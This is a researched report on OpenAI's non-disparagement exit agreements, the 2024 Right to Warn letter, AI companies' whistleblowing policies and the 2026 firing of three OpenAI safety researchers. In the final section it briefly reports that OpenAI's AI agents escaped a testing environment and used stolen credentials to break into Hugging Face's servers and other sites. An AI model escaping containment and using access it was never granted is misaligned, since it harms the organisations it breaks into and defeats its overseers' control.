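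The crew could have recognised that changing a test in the middle of the night was a mistake without knowing anything about graphite displacers. But psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them typical of Soviet nuclear workers, "no better, but no worse" than crews elsewhere. If so, another crew could have made the same mistake at any of the other RBMKs. The designers had to expect operators like these, so blaming the operators was a poor reason for leaving the rods as they were.

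## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 dispute over non-disparagement

Soviet nuclear specialists who criticised the RBMK could lose their clearance for secret work, and with it their careers. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company and never to reveal the promise. The public learned of this after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement.

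### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests over time. Once an employee has worked long enough for a portion to vest, they normally own it for good. At OpenAI, an employee's vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, first described the exit agreement publicly in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). Anyone who declined to sign the agreement, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. In a second Vox article, Piper traced this threat to the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. Under those documents, former employees had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested equity.

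A general release usually waives legal claims against an employer, but OpenAI's went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post by Adam Scholl and others on the forum LessWrong, quotes its main clauses. Former employees promised not to disparage OpenAI to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation, and to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". They also promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors, and accepted liability for all the damage a breach might cause the company.

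People who had signed disagreed about how much this covered. Scholl and his co-authors thought the non-interference clause might forbid anything that hurt OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it only barred people from stealing the company's business relationships, and they added a note that he might be right. The non-disparagement clause, as quoted, makes no exception for true statements, but Beth Barnes, who now leads research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had assumed when she signed that the company could not possibly mean to forbid reasonable, factual criticism.

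Some people had far less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the original seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

OpenAI could also apply pressure by excluding people from equity sales. Because it was a private company, employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranged, and the incorporation documents let OpenAI decide who could take part. When one former employee hired a lawyer and challenged the threat to cancel his equity, the company sent him new papers warning that he would be ineligible for future tender offers if he did not sign. He would have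 kept the equity but might never have been able to sell it. OpenAI warns on its page about unauthorised equity transactions that it will not recognise sales that break its transfer restrictions.

### Why a threat to earned pay differs from an offer of severance

Companies often pay departing employees to promise not to criticise the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee has $1 million in vested equity. Her company could offer her $50,000 in severance pay for signing such a promise, or it could offer nothing and threaten to cancel her equity if she refuses.

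| What the company does | She signs | She refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offers new severance | $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Threatens vested equity | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The first company pays her $50,000 for her silence, and if she turns the money down, she still leaves with everything she earned. The second company pays nothing for her silence, and she loses $1 million if she speaks freely. The second company can also demand much broader terms because she has much more to lose by refusing.

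Contract law normally requires each side to give the other something, called consideration. Piper found that the consideration OpenAI listed for the employee's signature was permission to keep equity that had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told her that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI made a more conventional offer to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it had fired shortly before his first equity would have vested. By Aschenbrenner's own account, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8* (2024), the company offered him the equity, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Mowshowitz accepted that this was a real payment for a signature, but suspected that OpenAI had timed the dismissal to gain leverage.

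### Kokotajlo's refusal and what it put at risk

Kokotajlo had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. When he resigned, he wrote on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI systems generally smarter than humans). If he had signed the exit agreement, that statement could have breached it.

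In a June 2024 statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, Kokotajlo said that he and his wife had thought hard about the choice and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision. In May he had written that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a little.

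He made that remark in a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, who had suggested that donors might repay some of his loss. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and he gave no dollar figure. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that news outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Some outlets may have given the value of the equity and others the family's total wealth, since $1.7 million is 85 per cent of $2 million, but this is a guess. The percentage is better evidence because it comes from Kokotajlo.

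In the end he seems to have kept the equity. According to AIWI, Piper later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of her first article. The company then promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity.

### What Altman and his colleagues knew

Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When Piper asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

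Even if OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat could still have worked, since a company has no need to punish people who sign. Kokotajlo's case did not test the claim that OpenAI had never done so, because he left in April and his 60 days from departure had not run out by 17 May.

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

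Piper's second article, published on 22 May, made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter stating plainly that employees must sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave OpenAI its power over former employees' equity. Piper asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress they had caused but did not answer the question.

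Altman's signatures show that he formally approved the documents, but not that he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. AIWI overstates Vox's findings when it says Vox reported that senior leaders were aware of the provisions. Kwon is less likely to have missed the threat, because the letter he signed stated it in a single sentence.

A month before Kwon's message was mid-to-late April, around the time Kokotajlo resigned, so his refusal may have drawn the team's attention to the clause. But on 11 May Kokotajlo was still writing about "the equity I gave up". If OpenAI had already decided that the threat was a mistake, nobody seems to have told him, the person it most affected, until Piper's article appeared.

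Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, stated in a court declaration in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was in them. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Markov was one of a group of former staff who asked to submit their views in Musk's case against the company. His interests were mixed, since he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but had a large part of his savings in OpenAI equity and stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to his accusation. Goldman quotes the accusation without citing a new document to support it, so the signatures remain the best public evidence.

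### How OpenAI released its former staff

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the employee. It wrote to former staff the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

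OpenAI told some recipients that it was "releasing" them from the ban on disparagement, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. Barnes pointed out that under the original agreement any change needed a document signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear. She had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

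The secrecy clause made it hard to find out who was free to speak. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce the release, then realised that the agreement still forbade mentioning it, and got permission from the company's human resources department. Scholl and his co-authors estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but they had found only five who publicly reported being released. They proposed that everyone who was free to speak should say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable.

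Piper replied that she was confident OpenAI had released people widely. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the announcement, and all of them later told her that the company had released them, as did many others. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive an email, but in every case she knew of, they could get a release by asking. She had heard from nobody whom the company had refused. People willing to talk to a journalist may not be typical, but her evidence is still better than the count of people who announced their release publicly, because most had little reason to do so.

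The exception for mutual agreements probably affected only a few people. Piper named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI, were likely in the same position. They were also among the people best placed to judge the company.

It is hard to know how much criticism the agreements prevented. Scholl and his co-authors worried that some people who may have signed them now evaluated AI models or worked on AI policy, including at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. The public could not tell whether such a person was silent by choice or because of a contract. Hilton thought that most of these jobs did not involve criticising OpenAI and that some people might never have noticed the clause. But he called it "highly inappropriate" for a company developing this technology to use such agreements so widely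 and keep them secret.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Their letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler is dated 1 July.

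The central rule in the complaint is Rule 21F-17(a). As Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) explains, it forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. A company can break the rule by using a contract that discourages such reports, even if it never sues anyone. According to Whistleblower Network News, the whistleblowers' law firm also cited laws on trade secrets and corporate fraud.

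The lawyers made four main accusations about OpenAI's employment and exit agreements:

- The bans on disparagement did not exempt reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Employees gave up the rewards that the government pays for successful reports.

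OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clauses, but the lawyers argued that the SEC should still act to send a signal to the rest of the industry. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, Legal Dive reported.

The rule would have helped an employee who wanted to tell the SEC that OpenAI had misled investors about its safety tests, but not one who simply thought a model was dangerous.

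AIWI reports that it is not publicly known whether the SEC took any direct action over the complaint. The SEC does not usually announce its investigations, so it may have looked into the matter and closed it. The complaint is separate from an earlier SEC investigation into whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled* reports that the SEC subpoenaed the company in that investigation in December 2023, after the board fired Altman and he returned.

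The SEC has continued to enforce the rule against other companies. On 22 May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker $148,000 because 148 former employees had signed separation agreements giving up any whistleblower reward. The whistleblowers' lawyers had accused OpenAI of using a similar waiver. Foot Locker had promptly taken steps to comply once the SEC contacted it, and it still paid the fine. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes that this was much less than many earlier penalties for similar violations. At the same rate of $1,000 per agreement, 500 agreements at OpenAI would cost:

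500 × $1,000 = $500,000

This is less than a third of the lowest estimate for Kokotajlo's equity alone. A fine of that size would do little to deter a company valued at $86 billion in an employee share sale in February 2024.

### The letters from Congress

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any provision that could penalise employees for raising concerns. Kwon replied on 31 July, and a later letter published by Senator Warren's office (2024) summarises his answers. He wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and had told them so in May and July. He also said that OpenAI had run an "Integrity Line" for anonymous reports since March, and that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed staff to report to any government agency.

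In May, OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, but the summary of Kwon's reply includes no such exception. Either the company had also released people with mutual agreements by the end of July, or someone left out the exception for brevity.

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI on 1 August, after his staff had twice asked the company for records. Grassley (2024) requested copies of the revised agreements and asked about any SEC investigations of OpenAI. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. Even one request would have shown that an employee believed the company's consent was necessary. He set a deadline of 15 August, but as the senior member of the minority party on the Senate Budget Committee, he could not compel answers by himself.

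On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked for more detail, including how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether any employees had suffered for making them. They also asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. The answer would matter to any employee whose contract forbade reports to the government that the handbook permitted.

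### Terms at other AI companies

In July 2024, people on LessWrong found out that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied there that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce it. AIWI's account mentions no threat to vested equity at Anthropic, which would be an important difference from OpenAI. But Anthropic did not start removing the terms until after the Vox articles, and it explained this publicly only when people asked.

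Most AI companies do not publish their employment contracts, so outsiders have to judge them by public statements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, scores companies on whether they have said that their agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. AIWI gives these scores from the edition it dates to January 2026:

| Company | Score out of 10 |
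| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | 0 |

A zero means the company has not publicly disclosed any such protection. Its contracts might still include one, or they might be as strict as OpenAI's once were.

At that time OpenAI was also the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Under the policy, which the company expanded in January 2026, staff may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI was concerned that the promise not to retaliate might not be legally binding, and that the people handling reports might not be clearly separate from the company's lawyers and executives.

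OpenAI's reforms did not prevent other companies from using similar terms. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would make agreements that waive its protections unenforceable.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a new model was trained, and a thief with a copy of the model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Unpublished safety tests can include instructions for misusing a model. Staff also need to discuss half-finished ideas without expecting them to appear in the press. In the LessWrong discussion about Kokotajlo, one person who had signed at least three NDAs with OpenAI, including one for a visit to give a talk, considered such agreements entirely reasonable but thought non-disparagement agreements were much more of a problem.

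None of these reasons required OpenAI's exit terms. Kokotajlo had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, and he remained under it after he refused the exit agreement, so his refusal released no trade secrets. His signature would have given OpenAI control over the opinions he could express, including those based on public information. The secrecy clause also prevented readers from knowing that a former employee's favourable or neutral remarks might be the only kind the contract allowed.

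A company can make a better argument for a narrow non-disparagement clause, because a former employee with a grudge can do real harm with an unfair accusation, and the company may be unable to answer without revealing confidential information. But defamation law already deals with false statements of fact, and a company that wants more protection can offer new money for a clause with an end date.

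Ordinary confidentiality agreements (NDAs) were the greater obstacle for many researchers. Barnes wrote that worries about financial penalties had never affected her decisions. In her experience, people held back mainly because NDAs covered whatever they had seen inside a company, because companies could informally make life harder for them or their colleagues, and because they wanted to remain neutral experts. The NDAs stayed in force when OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses. The open letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to loosen their confidentiality agreements as well.

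## The Right to Warn letter and how AI companies answered it

On 4 June 2024, eighteen days after Vox first described OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to let staff warn others about the risks of AI, in public and with confidential information if necessary.

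Five former OpenAI employees signed the letter by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, a former employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

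The thirteen signatures don't show how many colleagues agreed. But no current OpenAI employee signed by name, which fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation. Signing does not seem to have ruined anyone's career. According to AIWI, Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, and Hilton and Kokotajlo run research organisations. There is no public information about what happened to the six anonymous signatories.

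### The argument

The signatories reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI could do serious harm, from entrenching inequality to a loss of control over autonomous systems that ends in human extinction. The companies themselves acknowledge such risks.
2. The companies have a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work.
3. They have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.
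4. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold them to account.
5. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower law does not solve this, because it focuses on illegal acts and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

They concluded that the companies should promise to let employees speak.

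The letter's claim about whistleblower law was largely right in 2024. LawAI, a legal research institute, points to section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. California has since passed a law that also protects reports of some dangers that involve no violation.

The fourth step is more open to question, because outside groups such as METR also test AI models and publish what they find. But they depend on the companies for access. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*), AIWI founder Karl Koch said this puts evaluators in a difficult position, since OpenAI could refuse to work with them in future. Evaluators also see much less than the staff do.

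The signatories asked for voluntary promises from companies they did not trust to share information voluntarily. However, a promise not to punish employees for speaking is easier to check than a promise to be open, because an employee who is punished can say so publicly.

### The four principles

Under the first principle, a company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with equity or other benefits an employee has already earned. This was aimed at exit terms like OpenAI's. It covers only criticism "for risk-related concerns", so a company could still forbid a former employee to mock its products.

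Under the second principle, the company helps to set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns, meaning that they can check for themselves that the company cannot identify them. They should be able to send reports to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, none of which an ordinary company hotline reaches directly.

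The third principle, on open criticism, allows staff to discuss risks with the same three recipients or with the public, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. For example, a researcher could tell a newspaper that her employer rushes its safety tests, as long as she did not describe how the models work.

The fourth principle, which goes furthest, commits a company not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

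### An example of going public

Suppose an employee named Ana tests AI models. In 30 of 100 attempts, an unreleased model gives a novice workable instructions for sabotaging a town's water supply. No law forbids releasing the model, and the company plans to release it in six weeks. Ana's manager thinks the tests exaggerate the danger. Ana reports the results through the company's anonymous hotline and hears nothing for a month.

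Whether Ana may go public now depends on whether the hotline counts as an adequate process. If it leads only to the company's own compliance staff, it does not, because the signatories wanted routes to the board, regulators and independent experts. In that case she could go public at once, and she did not have to try the hotline first. If the company provides all three routes, she has to use them before she publishes anything confidential.

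| Information | When Ana could publish it |
| --- | --- |
| Her opinion that the company is careless about safety | At any time |
| The test result, and the fact that managers dismissed it | After an adequate process fails, or at once if none exists |
| The prompts that produced the instructions, and the instructions themselves | Never |
| How the company trained the model | Never |

The last two rows follow from the rule against unnecessary disclosure. The public can understand Ana's warning without the prompts or the training method.

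The second row is less certain. The third principle excludes trade secrets and the fourth does not mention them, so a company could argue that an unpublished test result is a trade secret. If that argument succeeded, the fourth principle would protect almost nothing. It makes more sense to limit the exclusion to information that a competitor could use to build a similar model.

The signatories also did not define failure. A month of silence might count, but they set no deadline. The letter is even less clear about what should happen if the board's experts study Ana's results carefully and decide the risk is acceptable. She may believe the process has failed when she only disagrees with its conclusion.

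### Objections

The most obvious objection is that people will leak things that ought to stay secret. OpenAI (2026) distinguished between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets when it announced its revised policy on raising concerns. The company still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects a disclosure, and cites the importance of its technology to American national security. The danger is real, because a frightened employee may misjudge which details are harmless, and nobody can take those details back once they are public.

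The fourth principle partly answers this objection. A company that sets up an adequate private process gains the right to hear most confidential warnings first, so the companies most worried about leaks have the most reason to create one. Employees can also get advice before they disclose anything. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information or where they work.

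Employees may also be wrong. AI risks are hard to judge, and in a survey of insiders that Koch described to The Cognitive Revolution, about half had little confidence in their ability to assess them. One respondent worried about turning minor issues into major crises. But a rule that protected only correct warnings would deter nearly everyone, because few people can be certain in advance. OpenAI's policy protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, even if they turn out to be mistaken. The second principle is meant to let experts hear concerns privately first, which reduces the damage from false alarms.

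Others may raise an alarm for selfish reasons, such as a grudge or a job with a competitor. The best evidence on motives comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, chosen at random from public lists of notable cases. At least 26 seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, while money was part of the motive in 8 cases. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, so most of them had a selfish reason to keep quiet.

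This sample is of little use for estimating how many alarms are false or malicious, because it contains only well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Two of the signatories now work for one of OpenAI's competitors, but the principles they proposed would restrict Anthropic just as much.

Another worry is that a right to warn would make employees less candid with each other. Staff may stop writing down half-formed doubts if any colleague might publish them, and the company would then find problems later. OpenAI's policy contains a milder version of this argument. It recommends raising safety concerns in ordinary working discussions where possible, because evaluating them often takes a lot of context.

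The signatories could reply that an employee can describe a risk without repeating what colleagues said about it. Punishing people also makes their colleagues less candid. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. In it, they said that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are in a dispute with the company, and neither side has offered any measurement of how candid OpenAI's staff are.

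The hardest objection to answer is that the fourth principle lets the employee decide when the other processes have failed. An employee who has spent months worrying about a model is badly placed to judge whether the company's answer was good enough. The company is no more neutral, and the principle as written doesn't name anyone else to settle the disagreement.

European law offers a way to repair this. According to the European appendix to the policy in which OpenAI (2026) sets out its reporting rules, the law may protect an employee who goes public in three situations:

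- The employee has already reported the concern, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
- The employee reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.
- The employee reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

A time limit would settle Ana's case if the company stayed silent. If the company acted and there was an honest disagreement about whether its action was appropriate, a time limit would not help, but a court could decide afterwards. The independent organisation in the letter's second principle might decide sooner, if both sides agreed in advance to accept its judgement.

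### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held first responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In the statement that AIWI quotes, she neither accepted nor rejected any of the four principles. Held also mentioned the company's anonymous Integrity Line, which predated the letter, and a Safety and Security Committee that it had formed the previous month. Google did not respond to journalists' requests for comment. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders found it very hard to tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments.

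OpenAI (2024) published its three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the old policy and judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of them. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived. AIWI still found no way to appeal an outcome and no plan to report how well the system worked.

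The new policy treats two kinds of report differently. If an employee reports misconduct, which includes deliberate breaches of the company's safety rules, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It assigns an investigator to credible allegations. If an employee reports an "AI Safety Concern", such as weak safeguards, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. AIWI praised the new deadlines without mentioning that they appear only in the section on misconduct.

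At OpenAI, Ana's report would probably count as a safety concern. The compliance team could close it once it had confirmed that the right managers knew about her results, even if she was correct about the danger. The team could also send the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but she could not require it to. She would be free to approach a government agency without telling the company, but giving confidential results to a newspaper would normally count as misconduct.

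### Which companies have published a policy

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second frontier AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic had not published its policies for other kinds of misconduct. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI noted that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had acted without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to. Ana could use this policy only if the release broke the scaling policy.

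The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of nine companies with such a public policy. Google's public code of conduct describes some reporting channels. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot obtain, and the company said it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks. The French company Mistral says it has a policy but has not published it. The institute found no public policy at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

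The institute also scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of its reporting system. Four of them correspond closely to what the signatories asked for, and the first row updates the institute's earlier scores for such agreements:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
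| Anonymous reporting with two-way communication | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for going public after other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

None of the other five companies averaged more than 1.0.

At least one score, OpenAI's 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, looks wrong, because OpenAI's policy says the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through its Integrity Line. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, the same as Google's. Google's scores are the hardest to check because they rest largely on its own answers to a questionnaire. Its 10 for protecting people who go public would mean it had accepted most of the fourth principle, but it has not published a policy that an employee could hold it to. OpenAI's 5 probably reflects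 the European appendix, which does not apply to staff in California.

Anthropic, by contrast, scored 0 on the fourth principle. Its staff have strong written protection if they report a breach of its scaling policy through approved channels, but the institute found no protection for staff who go to the press.

Meta's score of zero for agreements that block safety reports is consistent with its conduct. The Future of Life Institute reports that an emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The letter's first principle might not have helped her, since it covers only criticism about risks.

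All nine companies scored 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking retaliation and appeals. Koch told the magazine Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that he hoped Anthropic would publish such figures. Without them, outsiders can compare the companies' promises but cannot tell whether anyone uses the reporting channels or suffers for using them.

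### What insiders know about these channels

AIWI surveyed employees of frontier AI companies in 2025. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that 55 per cent of respondents either did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have or did not know where to find it. Most had received no training on the subject. More than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand a report or act on it.

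These figures are weaker than they sound because the show notes don't give the number of respondents and the sample was not random. If only 20 people had answered, 55 per cent would be 11 people, and even with a random sample the true share could be anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent. AIWI distributed the survey through its own contacts and a public appeal, so people already worried about whistleblowing were probably more likely to reply. Separately from the survey, AIWI interviewed about 170 AI governance researchers, along with some insiders.

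A second survey may provide better evidence. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is anonymous, so the organisers try to detect impostors by asking about details that only employees of these companies would know. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

Employees who do know about their company's channel still have reason to hesitate before using it. AIWI cites figures from the SEC, according to which 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company. People who reported internally first also made up 95 per cent of the documented retaliation cases. If both percentages described the same group of people, those who began inside the company would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator:

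(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

They do not describe the same group, so this is only a rough indication. But the direction is plausible, because an employer can punish only the people it knows about. This also helps explain why the signatories agreed to use a private process first, but only if it was anonymous and reached people outside the company.

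## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and other disclosures by AI insiders

The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted staff to be free to discuss risks with independent organisations. METR, which evaluates AI models, is one such organisation. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI brought it in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was the company's technical contact for the work. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information, but it has not published its evidence.

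### Late disclosures and the promise of outside auditors

The break-in became public in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Other incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and American government websites then came to light. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly knew about the wiki incident for months before outside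 researchers revealed it, while Koch, Turner and Scorah say it knew for weeks. In the week of the dismissals, the company alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents.

Meanwhile OpenAI was promising outsiders more access. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had given METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, six days of access, which critics thought was too short. On 12 September Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. On 29 September the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose four voluntary commitments included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Koch and his co-authors objected that the companies would be policing themselves.

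### The statements of 1 October and 8–9 October

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. In a statement that day, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Four days later, as Nolan noted, the public still did not know what the three had allegedly shared or with whom, and the three had not commented.

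They answered on 8 October with the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each also posted a short account on X. Korbak and colleagues addressed the letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee, and asked for it to circulate widely inside the company.

OpenAI replied the next morning. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's claim that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations.

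This second statement is firmer than the first but hardly more specific. OpenAI has publicly made the same accusation against all three researchers, so the specific reasons for each dismissal come only from the researchers themselves.

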